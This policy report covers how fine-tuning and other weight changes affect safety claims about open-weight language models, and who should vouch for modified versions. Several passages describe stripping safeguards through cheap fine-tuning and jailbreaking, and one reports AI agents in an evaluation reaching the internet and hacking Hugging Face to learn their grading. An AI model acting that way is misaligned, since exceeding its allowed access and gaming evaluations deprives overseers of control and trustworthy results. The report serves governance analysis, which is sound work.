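# Fine-tuning, open weights and safety claims about AI models: what survives modification, and who must show it

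## What a safety claim about a model says, and how models are modified

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program produces useful text. The companies that build these models test them before release and publish safety claims based on the results, such as that a model refuses dangerous requests or lacks the skill to help anyone make a weapon. After release, other people change the weights by training the model further on their own data, combining it with other models, or compressing it to run on a smaller machine. The developer ran its tests before these changes, and developers, regulators and researchers disagree about which claims still hold afterwards and who should check.

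Suppose a clinic downloads a released model and trains it on its own notes so that it drafts patient records in its staff's style. The developer had reported that the model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. This clinic is hypothetical, but two real projects resemble it. *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* (DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario and the University of Waterloo trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on the centre's redacted progress notes. Ten therapists then used it for three weeks each. In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) trained Llama 3 8B at a hospital in Seoul to extract facts about stroke patients from neurologists' notes. They used 450 annotated records and one Apple workstation, and the training took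 about six hours. Both teams gave privacy as a reason for using a model they controlled instead of sending patient data to a commercial service.

### How the weights change

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the longer and more expensive stage, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, and this is mostly where it learns to refuse requests. OpenAI taught its two open models to refuse illicit requests at this stage, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In this report, "base model" means the finished model as its original developer trained, tested and released it, although engineers also use the term for a model straight out of pre-training, before it has learned to refuse anything. A derivative is any model that someone makes by changing a base model's weights or adding trained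 weights to them.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It works much like post-training, except that somebody else picks the examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and the result is as large as the original. Each customised copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes. To reduce this burden, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a less demanding method called low-rank adaptation.

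LoRA produces an adapter, a small set of trained weights that works alongside the original ones while those stay fixed. A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it, and the correction must be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the setting Kim and colleagues chose, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78 percent of the number in W₀. B is set to zero at the start of training, so the adapted model is identical to the base model at first and moves away from it as training proceeds.

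On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced one adapter to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices. Storing a hundred customised versions then took about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. The owner can quickly swap one adapter for another, or permanently add BA to W₀, which leaves a matrix of the ordinary shape. People had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters by the time of *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on serving thousands of them at once. The 0.78 percent figure measures storage, though, and is a poor guide to how much behaviour can change. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on model quality.

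Other changes need no new training examples. Merging combines the weights of several models or adapters arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them. Direct editing alters chosen weights by calculation, for instance to replace a fact the model has stored, and pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Kim and colleagues used it to shrink their model from about 16 gigabytes to 4, and checked that the model kept more than 95 percent of its performance at their task. OpenAI quantized most of the gpt-oss weights itself before release, to 4.25 bits each, so that the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. A model may therefore be quantized before the developer tests it, as OpenAI's was, or afterwards by a user, as the hospital's was.

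Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. It is a borderline case of a derivative, because the second model can pick up the first's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning, merging, quantization and distillation among the changes known to impair a model's safety. Most research on how well safeguards resist modification has concentrated on fine-tuning, so there is less evidence about the other changes.

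### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads training data through a company's service, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer sends requests to the result. The company keeps the weights. It can inspect the data, test the derivative, filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts and act on problems it finds in the model. These controls do not guarantee safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that fine-tuning services can override the guardrails of hosted models too.

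An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. Many people call such models open source, usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Anyone who downloads the model can switch off any filter that came with it, since the filter is separate software. No one can observe from a central point how people use the copies. The clinic's requests, for example, run on its own computers, which protects its patients' privacy but also means the developer will never learn what the model was asked or what it answered.

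Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues observe, OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that it could neither add protections nor revoke access after release. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but users can ignore it. Because released weights cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*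 (2026) treats their misuse as a problem that countries share.

A developer can still release a model in stages before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could have stopped or reversed the rollout at any point before it published the weights.

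### Safety cases and the claims inside them

Other industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the standard engineering definition ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a case into objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which all of it holds. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical proof in any industry that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

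Modification most directly affects a safety case's scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a current model that people use through a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected abuse to staff. If the company published that model's weights, the case would no longer apply, even if every test result in it were correct. The sketch includes a buffer for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for extra training that uses on the order of 10 percent as much computation as pre-training. Changes that exceed the buffer require a new case.

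Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI focus on the decision to deploy, whereas engineers keep a case up to date from first design to decommissioning. The objection applies more strongly to open-weight models than to hosted ones, because once an open-weight model is deployed, the developer can no longer observe it and other people start to alter it. It is unclear who should then update the case.

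Few published claims about AI models come with a full safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual classification of the arguments that one would contain, and three of its categories matter for modified models.

A behaviour claim, or propensity claim, concerns what a model tends to do. The clinic's 99 percent figure is one such claim. It could mean, for example, that the developer sent the model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refused 990. Clymer and colleagues class arguments of this kind under trustworthiness. They focus much of their concern on inputs, because users may send requests unlike any in the test or find a rare one that triggers catastrophic misbehaviour. Fine-tuning adds a different problem because it changes the model, which may then respond differently even to the requests in the test.

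A capability ceiling is a claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task above a stated level, however willing it is and however hard someone tries to get its best performance. The developer chooses test tasks that anyone would have to be able to do to cause the harm, fine-tunes the model to perform them, and shows that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. In their version, the argument has to cover a model free of all restrictions, as it would be after an open release, and must still hold as people modify the model.

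The third kind of claim is that the model could do harm but safeguards prevent it. A safeguard may be outside the model, such as a filter on the developer's servers, or inside the weights, such as training designed to be hard to undo. A model's tamper resistance is how hard it is to remove its safeguards by changing its weights or internal states. Clymer and colleagues' control arguments deal mostly with measures outside the model, which tend to depend on other people's conduct. One of their example assumptions is that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. A conditional claim is one that holds only if someone else meets stated conditions.

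### One version or every reachable version

A test measures only the weights the developer released. After release, what matters is every version that someone could make from those weights. Let R(b) be the set of versions that can be made within a budget b, which covers training steps, data, computation, money and skill. R(0) contains only the released model. As b grows, the set gains versions and never loses any. With a budget large enough for an entire training run, someone could overwrite every weight, and R(b) would contain practically any model of that size and design, so no developer can keep a promise about "any modified version" without specifying a budget.

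The budget is hard to state because a large number of fine-tuning steps can require little time or money. Casper and colleagues remark that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that sounds strong when measured in steps can be inexpensive to defeat. Buhl and colleagues set their buffer as a share of pre-training computation. Tse and colleagues instead describe four groups: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. They also stress that these groups interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download for almost nothing, however much the team spent.

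The clinic's 99 percent figure describes R(0), the released weights, and by itself implies nothing about any other member of the set. A claim that every version in R(b) refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests would fail at modest budgets, since anyone who wants to can fine-tune a model to comply. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. A more promising claim is the narrower one that people who don't want to remove the refusals, such as the clinic's staff, will end up with a model that still has them. Only experiments can settle whether that claim is true.

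A capability ceiling already covers every version in R(b), since it requires even the most capable one to stay below the line. Testing one weak version therefore can't establish the claim, though a single version above the line would refute it. Nobody can test every version, so the developer has to look for the strongest one it can build, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in the malicious fine-tuning tests described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Tse and colleagues write that tests of this sort give tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. But the best version a developer finds gives only a lower bound on the best that exists. Treating it as an upper bound requires a further argument that nobody else will search better within the same budget. Clymer and colleagues explicitly state a premise of this kind, that the testers must be competitive with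 the people who would misuse the model, and they admit that it could be difficult to justify.

Which models a safeguard covers depends on where it sits. A filter on a company's servers covers the models the company runs behind it, including derivatives, but not downloaded copies. A safeguard in the weights is copied with them, and a claim about it is a claim about how large b must be before R(b) contains a version without the safeguard. Hosting also makes R(b) smaller, because customers can reach only the versions that the service agrees to train.

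The clinic's model is one member of R(b), and if the Seoul hospital is a guide, it can be reached on a small budget of several hundred records and an evening of computing. The model may soon change. Kim and colleagues used their reviewers' corrections to train the adapter further, and saved a copy before each update so that they could roll back. A clinic that works this way would have to say which version each of its tests applied to. It might also never have tested for refusals, because it had good reason to check whether the notes were accurate but, as far as it knew, no reason to ask the model for anything dangerous.

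Someone must produce the evidence and argument that a model is safe enough, a duty called the assurance burden. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable even when someone deliberately modifies an open-weight model to do harm, and the clinic intended no harm. Its case leaves open which of the developer's claims still hold for the clinic's model and who must show that they do.

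## The view that the original developer must answer for modified versions

On one view, the original developer must make the safety argument for the clinic's version as well as its own. The argument should cover every version in R(b), where b is a budget that ordinary modifiers or likely wrongdoers could afford. A developer that can't make this argument should withhold the weights or release them more narrowly. The view's main defenders would also give modifiers some duties, but they put the developer's first.

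### Why the developer

A model's weights become public because its developer chooses to publish them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models "come with no undo button". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes everything a developer does before release more important.

The developer is also the only party that can filter the training data before the model learns from it. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and Casper and colleagues report that it is hard to remove afterwards, so the best time to keep weapons knowledge out of a model is before the model has seen it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. One filter that Casper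 and colleagues describe needed less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The clinic could not apply such a filter without training a new model.

There are also far too many modifiers to supervise. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could plausibly inspect the few companies that train the most capable models, but not all the modifiers. Some modifiers also intend harm and would ignore any duty to test. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically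 to disable their safeguards.

### The "regulate upstream" option

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, turn this reasoning into a policy option called "regulate upstream", which would require the original developer to reduce the risks that other people's modifications create. They expect that such rules "will be necessary", mainly because modification can defeat the rules that governments are already writing. For example, a law might require a developer to train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons. If the law ignored modification, someone else could undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Williams and colleagues add that developers have the resources to act, that many already take some of the steps, and that the option keeps the number of regulated companies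 small.

They list seven kinds of duty. The last column of the table shows how the limits of open release, described in the previous section, affect each one.

| Duty on the original developer | Example | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Find out which modifications could raise risk, and reduce it | Yes, if the developer tests before release |
| Monitoring | Watch for fine-tuning on weapons-related data and revoke access | No |
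| Limits on modification | Block fine-tuning that uses more than 10 percent of the original training computation, or check it further | No |
| Vetting customers | Refuse anyone who has broken the rules with an earlier model | No |
| Buffers | Leave a margin in the safety case for likely modifications | Yes |
| Licence terms | Prohibit risky modifications and enforce the ban | Weakly |
| Sharing information | Tell modifiers what the model can do and where it fails | Yes |

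Licence terms are weak because the developer can rarely detect a breach. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

The option thus controls hosted fine-tuning much better than open weights, although the argument from irreversibility applies to open weights. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the duties would be impractical for open models. They also note that a regulator with power only over the original developer could do nothing about a modifier who made a model dangerous. A company might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do. Their final recommendation asks developers to determine which modifications would raise risk to an unacceptable level, and to add safeguards "where feasible and appropriate". Few safeguards may be feasible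 for an open-weight model, so the developer would have to rely mostly on testing and on the decision whether to release it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest in writing this view down. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and these duties became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

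For assessments of systemic risk, the chapter's glossary defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A company therefore can't base its case only on the version with full safeguards. It is less clear whether the definition covers versions that strangers make. A company's own copy without safeguards plainly counts, and it can serve as a proxy for what a stranger would get by removing them. The clinic's version would probably not count, since it is neither advanced nor widely used.

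Appendix 3.2, one of two appendices that set out how to test, says evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, including by fine-tuning it, and must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. The Code thus requires what Clymer and colleagues had treated as a premise. For protecting weights from theft, Samwald and colleagues describe an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros, but they give no budget for misusers. Without one, two companies could both claim to have matched the likely misusers after very different amounts of effort.

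Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires companies to test whether their safeguards hold up under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The more a company's case depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The company must also consider how likely the safeguard is to weaken in future. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin, and it must state in its report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold.

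The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the signatories, all of which have published open weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are not on the list. They may comply with the Act by other means, but they have not committed to the testing the Code describes.

### What developers do before release

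Published practice falls well short of the Code. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their evidence comes mostly from models released in 2025, so later releases may be better. They warn that without common tests, developers have a reason to add safeguards that look good in an evaluation but are easy to remove.

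Özcan and colleagues found something similar in mid-2025. Meta had a safety framework but released its latest open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it, which the framework did not require. Mistral offered a tool for moderating inputs but no further testing of capabilities. It has since signed the Code, which commits it to more if its models are advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter.

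Z.AI has endorsed a stricter standard in a framework written with Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They would judge an open model by what a well-resourced modifier could extract from it, and so treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. They consider full release appropriate only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the base model and its uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants. If the risk is tolerable only with further protection, they say the developer should restrict or stage the release, and if the risk is unacceptable, suspend it.

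This comes very close to the view that the developer must answer for modified versions, and a developer of open-weight models helped to write it. But it is guidance for the field, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set specific risk thresholds for open-weight models. A developer could follow the guidance faithfully and still decide for itself which risks are unacceptable.

### Can a developer foresee every modification?

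Critics object that a developer can't answer for changes it could not have predicted. Williams and colleagues largely accept the point, citing work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose among several of its own answers. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. People will invent further techniques after a model's release. Casper and colleagues say that even the known attacks are too many to try, since each can vary in its data, number of steps and settings, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another.

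A developer has a good reply when its claim is that a model's capabilities stay below a dangerous level. It doesn't need a list of modifications if the strongest version it can build falls far short of that level. New techniques might still raise a model above it, so the Code's safety margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that failed to elicit the model's full capabilities. The reply depends on that margin being large enough, and if it proves too small, the developer can't recall the weights.

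The objection is much stronger against behaviour claims. No single worst case can represent all the ways a well-meaning modifier might accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A developer could fine-tune its model on a range of ordinary datasets, including some medical notes, and publish how far the refusal rate fell each time. The clinic would learn more from those results than from the original 99 percent figure, but they would still be an estimate based on other people's data. Only someone with the clinic's version could measure that version's refusals.

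### Would the duty deter open release?

Williams and colleagues worry that a developer that must answer for every modification could protect itself by forbidding modification. They add that the duty could entrench the leading companies and encourage them to monitor customers closely and store their conversations for long periods. People like the clinic's staff, who chose an open-weight model for privacy, would lose out. Tse and colleagues list others who would lose, including speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect and researchers who need access to a model's internals.

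Defenders reply that the duty should apply only to the most capable models. The Code's safety chapter and the framework of Tse and colleagues both have this limit. Tse and colleagues also point to options between open and closed release. For instance, a developer could let only approved users download a model, which would let a hospital keep its data on site. A copy could still leak, but fewer people would have one.

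How much this duty deters open release depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. If the model is harmless without them, the developer only has to pay for a round of testing before publishing. If it is dangerous without them, the developer must show that people can't easily remove them, which is currently very hard. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed the protections meant to resist misuse. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with credible evidence that a model's risks can be effectively mitigated, a standard that currently amounts to a ban for dangerous models. Supporters of the view can accept this result, but they should not describe the duty as only a testing requirement.

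### Rivals' models and marginal risk

Developers can also argue that withholding a model would achieve nothing. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. If an equally capable model is already available to download, a wrongdoer gains little from a new one, and its developer arguably has little to answer for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about the practical knowledge needed for biological work. Open models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed comparably, so on that measure gpt-oss added little to what was already public.

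The Code uses the same reasoning in one place, where it exempts a company from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption covers only security, so the company must still assess the model and test its safeguards. Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk to decide how closely a release should be examined. They would require the most scrutiny for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, and much less for one well below them.

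But they give two reasons why the comparison can't settle the matter. First, most evaluations don't systematically measure a model against the alternatives, so a claim of low marginal risk often lacks evidence. Second, small increases can add up. Suppose five developers publish models one after another, each scoring three points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only three points, but together they added fifteen. A ceiling fixed in advance would catch this total increase, which a comparison with the latest rival would miss.

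A closed model with the same skills is a fair baseline for an open one only if wrongdoers can get the closed model to help them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with advanced biological and chemical skills, which narrows the difference between closed and open models. Some difference remains because the company running a closed model can still close an abuser's account or fix a weakness.

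Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This makes restraint by a single developer less useful, which is a reason to place the same duty on all developers. Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed the Code, so a signatory can still point to rivals who have made no such promise.

Marginal risk matters most when someone is looking for a model to misuse. The clinic, which has no such aim, needs to know whether its own version still refuses dangerous requests. Learning that other models are equally capable doesn't help it find out.

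## The view that whoever modifies and deploys the model must answer for it

On the opposing view, the clinic must make the safety argument for its own version, and the original developer answers only for the model it released. Defenders argue that responsibility should follow control, and the clinic controls both its training data and its use of the result. They also argue that safety depends so heavily on use that nobody can certify a model as safe in isolation.

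### Responsibility follows control

Developers rarely have the staff or specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every field, as Williams and colleagues point out, so modifiers do most of this work. Their knowledge of the field also helps them judge safety. Unlike the developer, the clinic knows that its therapists will use the model to draft notes about children, that a wrong detail could mislead the next therapist, and that nobody on the staff is likely to ask about nerve agents. The clinic can also switch its version off, which the developer can't do.

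Williams and colleagues call the policy version of this view "regulate downstream". It would place legal duties directly on modifiers, who might have to test for new dangerous capabilities, update the developer's documentation, report incidents, or avoid training on data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. A regulator could then act against a modifier without going through the original developer, and well-meaning modifiers would know their legal obligations. Even a light duty to register would show regulators who is modifying models and how.

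### How regulators treat altered drugs and aircraft

Older industries have had to decide who vouches for a changed product, and Williams and colleagues review several of them. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, a company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the approved brand-name original. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks for evidence that the two have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. The original maker doesn't have to test the copy.

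Companies also alter drugs that are already on the market. In the EU and the UK, a company can make a minor change, such as a small adjustment to manufacturing, by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval in advance for a major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Under this rule, whoever changes a product must justify the change. But that company is often the original maker, so the rule doesn't show how two companies should divide the work.

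Aircraft are a closer comparison. A manufacturer must obtain a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets safety rules, before anyone can use the aircraft commercially. If another company later wants to fit winglets, the upturned wing tips that save fuel, it needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test and document how the winglets affect the performance and safety of the whole aircraft, with the manufacturer's certified design as the baseline. Williams and colleagues mention no duty on the manufacturer to test other firms' winglets. Regulators ask for less when a change has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength, and they may treat an extensive redesign as a new aircraft.

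If the clinic followed the winglet company's example, it would check how its training had changed the model's refusals as well as its notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that whoever modifies a model could have to show that the new version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, with little or no oversight of minor updates and a full re-evaluation after major ones.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the winglet company starts from a certificate that the manufacturer had to earn. AI models generally have no such certificate, so the clinic may have nothing comparable to build on. The aircraft rules therefore support a duty on modifiers only in addition to the developer's. Engineers can also sort aircraft changes by physical measurements, but the size of a fine-tuning run is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A rule that exempted small changes would exempt the fine-tuning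 in an experiment cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, where ten training examples, costing under 20 cents, compromised a hosted model's safeguards.

In some industries, the duty falls on the supplier instead. Under EU law, anyone selling chemicals that could go into a bomb, such as ammonium nitrate, must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Regulators seem to hold the modifier responsible when it is an identifiable company seeking permission to sell something, and the supplier when a buyer could disappear with the product. Those who download open-weight models include both identifiable companies of this kind and people who could disappear with the weights.

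### Can anyone certify a model as safe?

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), is the best-known statement of the argument from use. One of its examples is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to lure someone to a harmful web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the linked page, which is not shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse ordinary office emails.

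Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model certain not to help anyone make a biological weapon would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering, because most of the questions a weapon maker would ask concern general laboratory work. Nor would a perfectly truthful model stop propaganda. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. By this argument, the developer's 99 percent refusal figure gave the clinic little evidence of safety even before the clinic changed the weights.

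A model can also fail in a new setting without any malice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This shows why a maker's tests can't replace measurements where the model is used, though the tool was a predictive model and not a language model.

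Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mostly to misuse, and they allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the conditions of deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Capability ceilings support O'Keefe's view, because a model that can't help with a weapon however hard anyone tries can't help with one in any context.

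Such a model might also be useless for much legitimate biology. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar loss elsewhere. They consider it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because it can't distinguish the ones the subject agreed to. Their disagreement with O'Keefe is then about how much legitimate use each restriction would prevent, which will differ between emails, images and virology.

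The benefits of restriction also look larger than they did in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that information on making pathogens was already easy to find online. Leading developers and the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

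The argument is even harder to apply to harm that occurs without a malicious user. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Both the agents' behaviour and a test environment from which they could reach the internet contributed to the incident, so a developer that had examined only one of these would have missed part of the cause.

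Even if safety depends on context, it doesn't follow that the modifier should answer for it. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, placed where attackers use a model's output. The people who run these defences are usually neither developers nor modifiers. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that developers should, morally, bear some of the costs of misuse, and they call the question of responsibility "extremely messy". Their argument makes the clinic the right party to check its own use, because the clinic controls the context, but in the phishing case the fraudster controls it.

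### Open access and resilience

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that holding developers responsible by restricting what they release could make matters worse. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs, so open-weight models are among the few kinds of AI that much of the world can run and adapt itself. Gomes argues that restricting releases without providing a supervised alternative would drive people towards informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation.

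The evidence for this comes mainly from related cases. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People do get round bans on chips and chatbots, but neither finding measures what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. Gomes also accepts that access limits can reduce real risks in some cases.

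Gomes only partly supports placing responsibility on modifiers, and would hold both deployers of modified models and companies that distribute open weights commercially liable for harm. Gomes would also build safeguards into chips, starting with a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computation. But Gomes criticises the EU's rules because the most dangerous modifications use too little computation to count as significant under them. Unless its threshold were very low, the proposed record would miss those modifications too.

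Others expect some safeguards to fail. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a broad set of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience here means society's ability to adapt to what AI makes possible, including misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) set out a three-step cycle of adaptation and defined resilience by how well a society can carry it out.

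The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives examples of resilience measures, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures, and better cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford much of it. These measures are useful when models can be modified because they work without anyone having to establish which version caused the harm. Clean indoor air, for example, slows a pathogen whether its maker used a base model, a derivative or no AI at all.

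Calling resilience "most neglected" is harder to defend now that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, as Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But that money still has to be turned into working defences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

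Resilience also doesn't change who must show that a modified model is safe. It reduces the damage when developers and modifiers fail, but it doesn't show whether the clinic's model still refuses dangerous requests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. The OpenAI Foundation's money is one way to cover part of that cost with wealth from AI development, but it is voluntary.

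### What modifiers lack

The clinic has its own notes and its own version of the model, but it probably doesn't have the developer's training data and dangerous test requests, or the money to hire specialists. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that modifiers may know only part of how a model was developed, so they may weaken a safeguard without realising it. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service may be unable to repair the damage even after finding it, though someone with the weights is better placed to do so.

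High compliance costs could push small companies out of the market, or lead them to ignore the rules and hope that nobody checks. Williams and colleagues also worry that safety cases would get worse if many more organisations had to write them, because the work takes expertise.

Defenders can reply that the modifier's duty need not match the developer's. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could meet it by showing that its version stays within the bounds of the developer's safety case, and by amending the existing documentation instead of writing its own. Similarly, the winglet company doesn't recertify the engines. But this works only if the developer has written a safety case, stated its limits and let modifiers see it. Few published safety claims come with a safety case. Williams and colleagues accept that governments may need to regulate developers as well, so that modifiers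 can get the documents they need. The approach also assumes that modifiers can run meaningful tests.

### Where there is no responsible deployer

A deployer can protect people with measures outside the model. The clinic could put a filter in front of its version, give only its therapists access to the model, and keep records of use. But if it published its weights, anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter, and the clinic would lose control just as the original developer did. If responsibility follows control, it would pass to each new user in turn, and could end with someone who wants to cause harm.

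Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. These standards would cover companies that run modified models for the public, but would do little about someone who uses a private computer to run a model stripped of its safeguards. That is the case that most worries people who want to hold the developer responsible.

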